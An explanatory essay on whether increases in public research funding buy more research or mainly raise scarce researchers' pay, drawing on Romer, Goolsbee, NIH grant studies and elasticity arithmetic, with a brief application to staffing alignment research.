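# Whether public research money buys more research or raises scarce researchers' pay

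## How a research budget divides between pay and people

Governments fund research because companies do too little of it on their own, since many of the people who benefit from a discovery never pay for it. John Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, cites an estimate that research and development (R&D) by US firms between 1980 and 2000 returned about three times as much to society as to the firm. How much research a government gets for its money depends partly on what researchers earn. Public spending can raise their pay, and economists disagree about how much. This disagreement now matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

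When a government raises its research budget by a tenth, the country can get a tenth more research if enough qualified people are willing to do the extra work at current pay. If nobody else is qualified, laboratories that want to grow can only hire from one another, so they have to offer higher pay. They then spend the whole increase on higher salaries for the same people doing the same work.

Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, put the problem as a piece of arithmetic. Leave equipment aside for the moment. If E is total research spending, N the number of researchers and w their average pay, then

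E = N × w.

A rise in research spending (E) must raise the number of researchers (N), their pay (w) or both, but the identity does not determine how the increase divides between them. Romer gave the example of raising research spending by 1 percent of US GDP, which was then about $100 billion a year. At $200,000 to hire and equip each worker, this would take roughly 500,000 more people, and Romer thought policymakers had to confront where those people would come from.

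Official figures do not help the minister much here, because statistical agencies put total spending, E, in their headlines. *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), reports that spending in 2023 was about 4% higher than in 2022. *Useful Stats*, a series from SSTI, a US non-profit that follows technology policy, found almost no increase after adjusting for inflation.

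Even the adjusted figure does not measure N. GDP deflators cover the whole economy rather than focusing on R&D, as NCSES notes in its university statistics. Suppose researchers' pay rises 5% in a year when prices in general rise 2%. A laboratory that keeps the same staff then records about 3% "real" growth in research.

Agencies also count researchers, but NCSES warns that companies differ in how they report research employees, including whether someone works on research full time. When NCSES redesigned its business survey in 2008, the reported number of scientists and engineers dropped unexpectedly, possibly because the instructions had improved. Spending and researcher numbers can also follow different trends for decades. According to Van Reenen, US spending on R&D has stayed between 2.5% and 2.7% of GDP since 1981, while the number of researchers per thousand workers rose from 5.3 in 1981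 to 9.2 in 2017.

N is also only a proxy for what the public wants, the results that researchers produce. A pay rise that keeps one very good scientist in the field may do more for those results than three mediocre hires. Still, N is a much closer proxy than E.

### The elasticity split

The split of a research budget between higher pay and more researchers depends on how readily people enter research when pay rises. The supply elasticity of researchers, η (eta), is the percentage by which the number of working researchers rises when their pay rises by 1%. Economists call supply inelastic when η is low.

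Suppose that N = A × w^η, where A stands for everything apart from pay that brings people into research, such as training places and visas. Substituting this into the identity E = N × w gives E = A × w^(1+η). For small changes, a 1% rise in pay therefore goes with a (1+η)% rise in spending, so a 1% rise in spending raises pay by 1/(1+η)%. The percentage rise in researcher numbers is η times the rise in pay, or η/(1+η)%. The two increases add up to the 1% rise in spending, as the identity requires.

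For the minister's 10%, the split looks like this. The last column brings equipment and other costs back in, on assumptions explained below.

| Supply elasticity (η) | Rise in pay | Rise in researcher numbers | Rise in all research inputs, with labour at 70% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 8.3% |

(Percentages compound, so for a rise as large as 10% the exact figures for pay and numbers in the lower three rows are about a tenth of a point smaller.)

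With an elasticity (η) of 1, half of a budget increase goes to higher pay. For three quarters to go to additional people, η would have to be 3.

The top row is Romer's first case, in which the number of scientists and engineers is fixed. Van Reenen thinks a completely fixed supply is unlikely, especially for a country that admits foreign researchers, but he accepts that supply may be hard to expand in the short run. η therefore depends on the period considered and on how broadly the field is defined. Within a year, extra researchers can come only from other jobs, retirement or abroad, but over ten years they can also come from school. Physicists can become climate modellers faster than a country can produce more physicists, so η for climate modelling alone should be higher than η for science as a whole.

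The minister's budget is only part of the market. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates that the federal government funded $148 billion of the $792 billion spent on U.S. R&D in 2024 (both in 2017 dollars), or about 19%. A 10% increase in federal funding therefore amounts to about 2% more research spending, and that 2% is divided between higher pay and more people.

Because the rise in pay is spread across all researchers, it is small and easy to miss, and hiring at public laboratories alone makes the policy look more successful than it is. Suppose the government pays for a fifth of all research and raises its spending by 10%, companies keep their research budgets the same, and the number of researchers does not respond to pay (η is zero). Pay then rises by 2% everywhere. Public laboratories can hire nearly 8% more researchers, but companies can afford 2% fewer, so the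 national total does not change.

### Equipment, computing and materials

Laboratories buy other things besides people's time, and the supply of most of them is easier to expand than the supply of experienced scientists. How much this matters depends on labour's share of research costs.

US companies performed $721.8 billion of R&D in the country in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. Salaries, wages and benefits accounted for $387.6 billion (54%), pay in company stock for $84.7 billion, and temporary staff for $30.6 billion. The three items total $502.9 billion, or about 70%. Their share was 69% in 2021, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, which groups the same items as labour costs, and 68% in 2022, based on the corresponding NCSES figures.

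Not all of the 70% is researchers' pay. About a third of the 2.1 million people that companies employed on R&D in the United States were technicians and support staff, who may be much easier to find than researchers.

Pay and benefits made up $51.5 billion, or 44%, of the $117.6 billion that US universities spent on research in the 2024 fiscal year, according to NCSES's *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost*. The full share going to pay is higher, because the $26.2 billion spent on indirect costs and the $10.5 billion passed to partner institutions also include salaries. The 44% figure has barely changed since 2010, when it was 42%, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

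In the minister's case, labour is 70% of costs. Suppose laboratories divide the extra money between people and everything else in the same proportions as before, and suppliers can provide more equipment, computing and materials at unchanged prices. Then 30% of the increase goes to non-labour inputs, and laboratories get 10% more of them even if η is zero. Weighted by cost, that is 3% more research inputs overall, the first figure in the table's last column.

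This is probably generous, because a chemist with a second microscope does not do much more chemistry. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of equipment, extra equipment without extra researchers produces nothing, so laboratories would put the whole increase into competing for staff. On that assumption, a 1% rise in the budget raises researcher numbers by η/(η + 0.7)% and pay by 1/(η + 0.7)%. With η at zero, the minister's 10% raises pay by 14% and adds no research. With η at 1, it raises pay and researcher numbers by about 6% each. Real laboratories fall somewhere between the two assumptions, and should be nearer the first in fields where computing can replace people's time.

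Romer argued that a need for more equipment does not justify general research subsidies. A government could subsidise equipment directly, he said, and save most of the money, since equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s.

### Pay capture, displacement and two kinds of subsidy

Pay capture is the share of an increase in research spending that goes to higher pay for the same work and buys no additional research right away. In the simple case without equipment, this share is 1/(1+η). Researchers still benefit from the money, and higher pay may draw students into the field later.

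Crowding out is a separate loss, in which public research spending reduces the research that companies or donors pay for. A company may take a grant for a project it would have paid for anyway. Romer cites work by Scott Wallsten, which found that recipients of a US grant programme for small firms seemed to substitute the grants for other funds, with little or no net increase in their research spending. Crowding in is the opposite effect, in which public spending leads companies or donors to pay for more research, as when a discovery in a public laboratory gives firms something worth developing.

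A research programme can both displace private spending and raise researchers' pay. Suppose a government spends $100 million, companies respond by cutting their own research budgets by $40 million, and η is 0.5. Total spending rises by $60 million, of which $40 million goes to higher pay and $20 million pays for additional researchers. Measuring only crowding out would show the $60 million of new research spending, but not how much of it went to higher pay. Romer stressed that however much a subsidy raises net spending, all of the increase may go to wages.

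A demand subsidy is public money that raises the demand for researchers. Grants, contracts and research tax credits are all demand subsidies. Tax credits grew from 6% of public support across OECD governments in 2000 to 18% in 2024, according to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). The elasticity split describes how demand subsidies divide between higher pay and more researchers.

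A supply subsidy raises the number of researchers through fellowships, training grants or easier immigration. In the algebra above, it increases A. If total spending stays the same, a 10% rise in A increases researcher numbers by about 10/(1+η)% and lowers pay by the same percentage. A low η, which makes a demand subsidy ineffective, therefore makes a supply subsidy effective, provided that the people it trains stay in research. Van Reenen adds that lower pay gives firms a reason to do more research, a gain that the fixed-spending assumption leaves out.

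### Why alignment research is a hard case

Alignment is a small field, and its scarcest people are research leads, experienced researchers who can set a research direction and supervise others. Becoming one takes more than a year. Frontier laboratories (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) want to hire the same people. When a public institute recruits a research lead from one of these companies' alignment teams, it fills a post but does not increase the total number of alignment researchers.

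Companies also have more money every year. According to OECD data reported by IT-Online, R&D spending by 60 of the world's largest corporate investors grew by 13.9% in real terms in the first half of 2026, and by 23% among those in software and computer services. Government R&D budgets fell by 2.7% in real terms across the OECD in 2025, and by 7.8% in the United States. Companies can also pay in stock, which a university or a ministry cannot match.

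None of this establishes the value of η for alignment. A small field next to a very large one can sometimes grow quickly, because a modest rise in pay, or just the existence of jobs, may draw people from the rest of machine learning. That argument is much stronger for junior researchers than for research leads. But if each lead can supervise only a few juniors, the shortage of leads limits how many newcomers a programme can use, whatever it pays them.

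There are four competing views of what a government should expect from research spending. The first is that public money mainly raises researchers' pay. The best-known evidence for this is Austan Goolsbee's finding that scientists' wages in the United States rose substantially with federal research spending. The second is that public money does buy more research, because better pay draws enough people into the field or because public projects attract company money. The third, which Romer and Van Reenen find most promising, is that a government should pay to train researchers first, so that there are researchers to hire with later spending. The fourth is that the pace of spending matters as much as the amount. Training takes years, so a budget that grows steadily will add more researchers than one that doubles and then stops growing.

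## The case that public money mainly raises researchers' pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and researchers take years to train. Goolsbee (1998) therefore argued, in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, that a significant fraction of any increase in government research spending goes into higher wages.

Suppose a defence contractor wins a government contract and needs fifty electrical engineers by the spring. Universities can't train them by then, so the contractor offers more money to engineers who already have jobs, and other employers have to match the offer or lose staff. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) quotes Goolsbee's own example of a computer manufacturer that has no federal funding but still has to pay its engineers more. Its research costs more, so it can afford less of it.

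In this market-wide pay effect, pay rises across a whole field, including at employers that received no public money. Goolsbee counted the lost research as crowding out, even though no company had replaced its own research spending with a grant. The magazine covered his work when TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, wanted the government to double its spending on basic research. A year earlier, TechNet had lobbied for more immigrant visas, arguing that engineers were scarce. If they were, the new subsidy would have raised the wage bills of TechNet's own members.

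Goolsbee accepted that higher pay would eventually draw more people into science, but he thought that raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to get them. The cost is easy to work out. To gain one more researcher, a country has to pay that person's salary, w, plus the small raise that brings the person in and that everyone else gets too. For small changes the total is

w × (1 + 1/η),

where η is the supply elasticity of researchers. Take 100,000 engineers who earn $100,000 a year, with η at 1. Getting 5,000 more requires a 5% raise. The new engineers cost $525 million a year and the raise for the existing ones costs another $500 million, so each extra engineer costs $205,000. With η at 0.5 the figure is about $300,000.

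### What Goolsbee measured

Goolsbee compared federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 with the wages of scientists and engineers, which he took from the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. If the supply of these workers is inelastic, their pay should rise when the government spends more and fall back when it spends less.

Romer thought direct federal spending suited this test well. A tax credit gives firms a reason to relabel other spending as research, so nobody can be sure how much of the extra research is real. US tax authorities were rejecting 20% to 30% of the spending that firms claimed. When the government itself pays for a missile programme, there is much less doubt that the spending took place.

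Romer picked out the example of the defence build-up of the early 1980s. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a fraction of GDP. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5%.

The differences between occupations are better evidence than either number. According to Forbes ASAP, Goolsbee found a major effect on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raise. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay in both groups, so the pattern fits the view that defence money was bidding up defence skills. The comparison is imperfect because the pay of mining and chemical engineers also depends on oil and metal prices. The pattern also suggests that few chemical engineers could retrain quickly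 for defence work. If many had, their old employers would have had to raise pay too.

The 1980–84 figures give a value of η only if we assume that the federal government paid for all research by physicists and that spending on them rose by the same 11% as the total. Higher pay would then account for 6.2 of the 11 percentage points, which implies an η of about 0.8. Under the same assumptions, η is about 1.2 for aeronautical engineers.

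But companies and universities also paid for some of this research. If the government paid for half of it and other budgets stayed the same, total spending on physicists rose by only 5.5%. That is less than the rise in their pay, so the number of physicists would have had to fall. More likely, an unusually large share of the spending in a defence build-up goes to physicists. If total spending on them rose by 20%, a 6.2% raise is consistent with an η of about 2.2, and more than two thirds of the extra money went to additional physicists. The 6.2% raise is therefore evidence that public money increased pay, but it doesn't show how much research the money bought, because that depends on how much of the build-up went to physicists.

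### The claim that standard estimates are 30 to 50% too high

Evaluators usually judge a research subsidy by how much extra research spending follows it. If researchers' pay has also risen, part of that extra spending went to higher pay rather than more research. Goolsbee concluded that, because of this, conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50% too high.

If an estimate is 30% too high, $130 of measured new research is really $100. Higher pay accounts for the other $30, or 23% of the measured increase. If the estimate is 50% too high, higher pay accounts for a third. So even at the top of Goolsbee's range, about two thirds of the money bought research. If labour makes up 70% of research costs and other inputs grow in step with spending, his range corresponds to an η between about 1 and 2. The supply of research workers is then a good deal more responsive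 than his description of it as "quite inelastic" might suggest.

Forbes ASAP nevertheless reported that most of the money had gone to higher salaries. Both accounts could be right if the magazine also counted the raises that other employers had to give. Suppose the government pays for half of all research by engineers, raises its budget by 10%, and pushes up engineers' pay by 4% everywhere. The raises cost all employers together an amount equal to 8% of the government's original budget, or four fifths of the increase. But companies bear half of that cost, so higher pay uses up only about 4 points of the government's 10% increase. The government can hire nearly 6% more engineers, while companies that keep their budgets fixed can employ about 4% fewer.

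That may be enough for a government that only wants its own projects staffed, but one that wants the country to do more research should care about total research, which rises by about 1% in this example.

### How far to trust the wage evidence

The years from 1968 to 1994 provide only 27 annual values of federal research spending. The survey covers many people in each year, but they all faced the same federal budget, which went through a few long rises and falls. Anything else that rose and fell with the budget could produce a similar pattern in wages. Romer himself called the data crude and was surprised that they showed such strong effects.

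Private demand can move pay by this much. The median earnings of computer scientists rose by 12 to 15% relative to those of engineers between 1995 and 2000, according to the National Academies' *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (2018). That is about twice the rise Goolsbee attributed to the defence build-up, and it came after federal research spending had fallen sharply with the end of the Cold War. Comparing defence engineers with other engineers controls for forces that affect all engineers alike, but it wouldn't control for, say, a private electronics boom that coincided with the build-up and raised the pay of electrical engineers in particular.

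Higher pay may also reflect more or better work. If physicists earned more in 1984 because they worked longer hours, the government got more physics for its money. If employers promoted people into harder jobs, or replaced weaker staff with better ones, some of the raise paid for better research. An analyst can adjust for age and schooling, but a household survey doesn't record how good a physicist is. Average pay can also understate the raise that experienced physicists received, because a build-up that draws in beginners pulls the average down.

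Not every employer has to match the market. Gibbs (2006), in *Returns to Skills and Personnel Management*, studied civilian scientists and engineers in US Defense Department laboratories between 1982 and 1996. Their extra pay for extra skill stayed largely flat, unlike in the private sector, yet the quality of new recruits held steady and the laboratories did not lose their better people. One explanation is that these scientists had skills specific to the defence industry. Romer mentions another possibility in a different context, citing Scott Stern's finding that people with doctorates accept substantially lower wages to keep doing science. Extra pay for skill differs from average pay, so Gibbs's results don't refute Goolsbee, but they do suggest that the market-wide pay effect is weaker for employers whose staff have reasons to stay.

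Defence is also unusual because much of the work is open only to citizens with a security clearance, which rules out many of the foreign researchers who could otherwise relieve a shortage. η is therefore probably lower there than in biology or software. It is probably also lower in the United States than in a small country, which can hire from abroad without much effect on world pay.

The largest limitation is that the build-up example covers only four years, while Romer puts the length of a doctorate at four to eight. A student who started one in 1980 because physicists' pay was rising might still have been in graduate school when the period ended. Goolsbee's figures therefore give a reasonable idea of what happens when a government raises spending quickly, but they are a poor guide to what the same spending would do over fifteen years.

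### Why every firm cannot hire at once

Romer's argument does not depend on wage data. A firm that receives a grant or a tax credit will hire more scientists, so from the firm's perspective the policy works. But if the country has a fixed number of scientists, firms cannot all employ more of them at once. Romer drew the supply of scientists as a vertical line, meaning η is zero.

Romer assumed that the supply of scientists doesn't respond to pay because students who don't know what scientists earn can't react when the pay goes up. He had a research assistant start applications to the top ten US graduate departments in each of six subjects, from mathematics to electrical engineering, and ask what their graduates earned. None of the 60 supplied the distribution of salaries, even after a second request, while seven of the top ten business schools included salary information in the application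 packet. This is suggestive, but students can also learn about pay from friends, newspapers and job advertisements, so it is weak evidence for an elasticity of exactly zero.

The adding-up argument is more useful as a warning about how to read evaluations. In a survey of research on public and private R&D spending, David, Hall and Toole (1999) pointed out that a single subsidised firm can reasonably expect to hire at the going rate, because it is a small part of the market. A study that compares it with other firms will miss a pay rise that affects all of them equally. Studies of national totals include the pay rise but count it as research spending. David and colleagues therefore expected studies of firms to find a somewhat weaker effect of public money on private spending than national studies do.

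Comparing firms can also mislead in another way. Romer discusses Josh Lerner's study of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which makes research grants to small US companies. Lerner found that sales and employment grew faster at companies with grants than at similar companies without them. Romer worried that the programme had simply picked promising companies. But even if the grants had been awarded at random, the comparison would overstate the gain in employment if the winners hired from the comparison group. Each engineer who moved would add one to the winners and take one from the other group, widening the gap by two without increasing the number of engineers in the country.

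### Three defences of research subsidies

One of three replies Romer considered in defence of subsidies is that laboratories can buy more equipment even if they can't find more people. He answered that subsidising equipment directly would be much cheaper. That seems right as a criticism of policy design, but it doesn't show that a general subsidy buys nothing. His figure for equipment leaves out materials, computing and services, some of which can replace scarce people.

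The second defence is that government may put scientists to better use. A grant programme that moves people from one firm to another could still benefit the country if their new projects are more valuable than their old ones. Romer replied that even the strongest supporters of these programmes hesitate to claim that officials allocate researchers better than the market does. He added that the defence can't justify the US research tax credit, because the credit is available to all firms.

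His point about the tax credit is hard to answer, but his reply on grants is too quick. Since companies ignore benefits that go to other people, an official doesn't need to judge business prospects better than an investor, and may only need to fund a kind of work that companies predictably neglect, such as basic research or vaccines for poor countries. When researchers' pay rises, companies also tend to drop the projects that were barely worth doing, so what the country loses may be worth less than the average private project. That depends on how much the dropped projects would have benefited everyone else, which can't be determined from wage data. Still, a government can get good value from a subsidy that adds no researchers if it chooses the field well.

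If better pay brings in more scientists in the long run, the vertical supply line describes only the first few years. Romer doubted that the US education system responded to pay this way. Scientists and engineers in research rose from about 0.3% of the labour force in 1950 to about 0.8% in the late 1960s, and then the share stopped growing. He saw no sign that demand for skill had fallen, because pay for skilled workers in general kept rising relative to pay for the unskilled.

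He thought undergraduate teaching was the bottleneck. Among white students, 12% entered university intending to study natural science and 9% engineering, but only 8% and 5% graduated in those subjects. He blamed universities that had fixed numbers of staff in other departments and little reason to make room for more scientists. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. The number of undergraduate degrees in computer science was about the same at the end of the 1990s as in the early 1980s, despite the personal computer and the internet.

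These figures are less damaging to the defence than Romer suggested. The research share of the labour force nearly tripled in the two decades before it levelled off, so the supply of researchers had been able to grow quickly. The share levelled off at about the time the US government was winding down the Apollo programme, and a fall in demand for researchers could explain that even if supply is responsive. Romer acknowledged that a fall in demand was logically possible, but his evidence against it concerns skilled workers as a whole, most of whom are not researchers. On the count Van Reenen uses, researchers per thousand workers rose by nearly three quarters between 1981 and 2017.

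Romer's own figures also show a large rise in the supply of new PhDs, mostly from abroad. US universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. Foreign students accounted for about 4,500 of the extra 6,500. Romer attributed the growth to increased support for university research, because professors use part of their grants to employ graduate students as research assistants. A research grant to a university therefore partly subsidizes the supply of researchers. But many of the new PhDs did not get the research careers they had trained for. The number of recent graduates in university posts grew by 6,000 between the early 1980s and 1995, all of it in postdoctoral and other non-faculty jobs.

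Wolff and Reinthaler (2008) later measured the long-run split more directly by comparing OECD countries in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*. They found that subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 12 to 13% for every 10% they raised research employment. If higher pay accounts for the whole difference, about a fifth of the extra spending went to raises, which is close to the bottom of Goolsbee's range, and most of the money bought more research.

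## The case that public money buys more research

Wolff and Reinthaler avoided the pay problem by counting researchers as well as spending. Other economists measure what researchers produce, such as patents, papers or economy-wide productivity growth. Higher pay inflates a spending figure but not a patent count. So if public money causes patents to rise, it has bought some research, or at least led existing researchers to produce more.

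This answers only part of the objection that public money raises researchers' pay. A third of a budget increase could go to higher pay even if the other two thirds bought enough patents to make the whole increase worthwhile. The patents could also come from researchers who left other employers, in which case the country would gain much less than the laboratory.

### What NIH grants add to company patenting

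The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more research than any other body in the world. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) estimated how many extra patents drug and biotechnology companies take out when the NIH spends more on an area of research.

The effect of public money on research is hard to measure because public and private money go to the same promising ideas. The success of the cancer drug Gleevec, for example, gave both the NIH and companies a reason to spend more on research into how cells signal to one another. Patents in that area would have risen even if the NIH had done nothing.

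The NIH's rules for awarding grants offer a way around this. Committees of scientists, each covering one scientific topic, score and rank the applications. The money belongs to separate institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. The cancer institute, for example, has to fund its applications in order of their committee rank until its budget runs out. An application that came fifth in cell signalling therefore competes equally with one that came fifth in tumour physiology, even if one committee had much stronger applications that year. The worst rank that still gets money is called the payline, and luck plays a large part in which applications near it are funded.

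Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on each side of every institute's payline each year. They defined a research area as a disease combined with a scientific topic, such as cancer and cell signalling. If an area had six of these applications, they expected three to win. If four won, the area had received a windfall. They used these windfalls to estimate the effect of extra money, adjusting for the committees' scores and for lasting differences between areas. An area's windfalls in the years before and after did not predict its current funding, as they probably would have if the NIH had been favouring fields with good prospects.

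The data covered 153,076 grants awarded between 1980 and 2005 and about 232,000 company patents granted up to 2012. Scientists acknowledge their grants in their papers, and patents cite papers, so a patent can be traced back to a grant. But a company might have paid for the same research itself if the NIH hadn't. The study therefore also counted every company patent that cited work on similar subjects, whoever had paid for it. If NIH money had simply replaced company money, this wider count would not have risen.

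An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to a little over five patents. A simpler method, which uses all the differences in funding between areas and not just those due to luck around the payline, gives 3.2 patents with a standard error of about 0.4. That estimate is much more precise but more exposed to the Gleevec problem. Because the two methods give similar answers, an effect of zero looks unlikely, though the payline evidence would be weak on its own.

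Over half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so a study that looked only for results within the same disease would have missed most of them. Azoulay and colleagues valued the patents in two ways. Using an estimate of the stock-market value of a drug patent, they got $30 million for each $10 million of NIH money, which they considered an upper bound. Using the sales of approved drugs, they got between $14 million and $28 million. They sensibly declined to report a rate of return, because sales are not profits and neither method includes the benefit to patients or research that nobody can patent.

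The study converted grants into 2010 dollars with a price index for biomedical research rather than the whole economy. If NIH spending pushes up biomedical pay and the index captures the rise, a grant of the same size counts as fewer dollars. The 2.7 patents are then the result of $10 million of research at constant research prices, and taxpayers get fewer patents for their money when pay rises.

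### Federal budgets and national productivity

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines the effect of research budgets on the productivity of American business as a whole. It uses total factor productivity, which is the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital.

They collected the research appropriations (the sums that Congress authorises agencies to spend) of the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019. These five agencies account for about 90% of federal research spending. Appropriations were a better starting point than spending because agencies can take years to spend the money, and companies may react to the news before then.

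Governments may also spend more on research when the economy is doing well, or as a stimulus when it is doing badly. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore read the budget documents, committee reports, presidential speeches and newspaper coverage behind 257 large changes in appropriations. They set aside 46 that were reactions to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the rest had long-term aims such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. They estimated what happened to the economy over the following 15 years, adjusting for other things that might predict productivity growth, including past productivity and the share prices of high-tech companies. The results were nearly the same when they used all 257 changes.

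To compare changes of different sizes, they expressed each one by its effect on the government's stock of research capital, which is accumulated research spending minus an allowance for obsolete knowledge. After an increase in non-defence research raised this stock by 1%, business productivity did not change for several years, then rose slowly. By the fifteenth year it was about 0.2% higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect is statistically clear from about the eighth year on.

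Some of that rise came from public infrastructure, which also raises productivity. State and local governments built more schools, roads and water systems after these increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed an estimate of this contribution and found that a 1% rise in research capital raised productivity by 0.11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09% to 0.15%.

This implies that an extra dollar of non-defence research capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to annual output, depending on the method. That is a return of 140% to 210% a year, before subtracting the 16 cents or so of each dollar that becomes obsolete annually. One of the central estimates is 171%, with a confidence interval of 107% to 222%. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) puts the return on public infrastructure at 12.4%. With a return of 171%, the government could replace the obsolete 16 cents each year by collecting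 about 9 cents in tax on each dollar of extra output.

Returns this high deserve some suspicion. The data cover 74 years, which is only about five separate periods of 15 years, and one of the largest changes in them is the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left out NASA, the estimated return barely changed, at 160%, but the confidence interval widened to between 62% and 401%. The estimates also became less certain when they left out the late 1950s and early 1960s. If something else raised productivity a decade after a research boom, and their adjustments failed to predict it, the estimates would count that gain as a return on research.

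They discuss a 2024 study by Dyèvre that offers some support from a different kind of evidence. It matched company accounts to patents and found that government research benefits other firms two to three times as much as private research does. Their own estimate exceeds a well-known estimate of 55% for the total return on private research by roughly the same ratio.

Fieldhouse and Mertens analysed defence research separately, because governments keep much of it secret and other firms can't build on secret work. They found no lasting rise in productivity after an increase in defence research. Using defence budgets alone, they estimated that a 1% rise in research capital lowered productivity by 0.13%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.2% to a rise of 0.04%. This estimate is far too imprecise to show that defence research lowers productivity, or even that it fails to raise it. Secrecy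 may explain the lack of a measured benefit, and so may the type of work. At the peak, up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went on developing products. More of each non-defence increase went to basic research, up to 32 cents of each dollar, and basic research funding stayed higher for longer. Defence research may also take more than 15 years to raise productivity.

The split between defence and non-defence research makes these results easier to reconcile with Goolsbee's. His best evidence comes from a defence build-up and covers four years. Fieldhouse and Mertens found their gains in non-defence research, and almost none in the first four years. It is quite possible that a rushed defence programme mostly bids up the pay of aeronautical engineers, while a long programme of health and space research makes the country richer.

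### Applicants who just missed a grant

Other research on the NIH payline is much less encouraging. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, compared individual scientists who applied for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000 and scored just above the payline with those who scored just below it. Winning a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a rise of 7%, which implies that applicants would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

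The $1.7 million that a paper appears to cost the taxpayer may overstate how much more money grant winners had, because scientists who narrowly missed a grant did not have to close their laboratories. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that funders compete to support good researchers, so a scientist who loses an NIH grant gets money from someone else. If that scientist raised $1.2 million from a foundation, for example, the winner would have only $500,000 more, and the extra paper would be the result of that $500,000.

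If the NIH had funded this scientist as well, the foundation could have given its $1.2 million to a third laboratory. Some of the research that an NIH grant makes possible therefore takes place in laboratories that never applied for the grant, and a comparison of winners with losers leaves that research out.

The small effect shows that scientists near the payline depend less on any one NIH grant than its size suggests. An agency shouldn't claim all of its grant holders' papers as results of its grants, since most of those papers would have appeared anyway. But the effect doesn't show what would happen if Congress cut the whole NIH budget by a tenth, because all the scientists who lost grants would then be looking for other money at the same time, and foundations couldn't replace it all.

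Other explanations for the result are less favorable to public funding. A laboratory that already publishes 14 papers in five years may have little use for more money, or may spend some of it on higher pay. To tell these explanations apart from competition among funders, we would need to know how much money each applicant had from every source and how many people it paid for. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery, so a scientist who used a grant for more ambitious work might look no more productive.

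If scientists can replace lost grants, Azoulay and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of NIH money too. Scientists in areas that were unlucky at the payline would have made up some of the difference with money from other funders, which would narrow the gap in patents between those areas and the lucky ones.

### Why comparing firms can hide a pay rise

Comparisons can also err in the opposite direction because, as David and colleagues warned, they miss a market-wide pay rise. Van Reenen traces this to the time control that economists usually include when they compare firms over several years, which removes any change common to all the firms in a given year. Without this control, a recession or a burst of inflation could look like the effect of a grant, but the control also removes the pay rise.

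Suppose two firms are a country's only employers of researchers, and each spends its $10 million research budget on 100 researchers at $100,000 each. The government gives one firm $5 million, which the firm adds to its research budget, while its rival's budget stays the same. If the country has only 200 researchers, the two firms now have $25 million to spend on the same 200 people, so pay rises to $125,000. The firm with the grant can then afford 120 researchers and its rival 80.

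An economist comparing the two firms would find that the one with the grant had gained 40 researchers relative to its rival. The economist would also find no effect on pay, because pay rose by 25% at both firms. But the country has the same number of researchers as before, and all of the extra money has gone into their salaries.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of the supply elasticity, η.

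| Supply elasticity (η) | Pay after the grant | Researchers at the firm with the grant | Researchers at its rival | Gain found by comparing the firms | Actual gain for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $125,000 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | $111,800 | 134 | 89 | 45 | 24 |
| Unlimited | $100,000 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The comparison gives almost the same result in every row, although the true gain ranges from zero to 50 researchers. An economist who found a gap of 45 would learn very little about whether the policy worked.

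Counting patents doesn't solve this. If every ten researchers produce one patent a year and η is zero, the firm with the grant goes from 10 patents to 12 and its rival goes from 10 to 8. Comparing the two firms then shows a gain of four patents, although the country produces no more patents than before.

Adding more firms to the comparison doesn't help either. With 1,000 firms of this size and η at zero, the firm with the grant gains about 50 researchers and each of the others loses about a twentieth of a researcher. No survey would detect a loss that small, but over 999 firms it adds up to the same 50 people.

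Jacob and Lefgren's comparison cannot rule out that public money raises researchers' pay, because scientists on both sides of the payline hire from the same pool at the same pay. Unsuccessful applicants find other money, which biases the estimate downward, but winners may hire people whom other laboratories wanted, which would bias it upward. The comparison does not show which bias is larger.

Azoulay and colleagues avoid this problem only in part. They checked whether companies had cut back in other areas of research when the NIH spent more in one, and found no sign of it. But the windfalls they study roughly cancel out within each institute. About half of the applications around a payline win, so one area's good luck is offset by bad luck in another, and the institute's total spending stays the same. There is therefore no reason to expect researchers' pay in general to change. The 2.7 patents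 measure the effect of giving one area more money at the going rate of pay.

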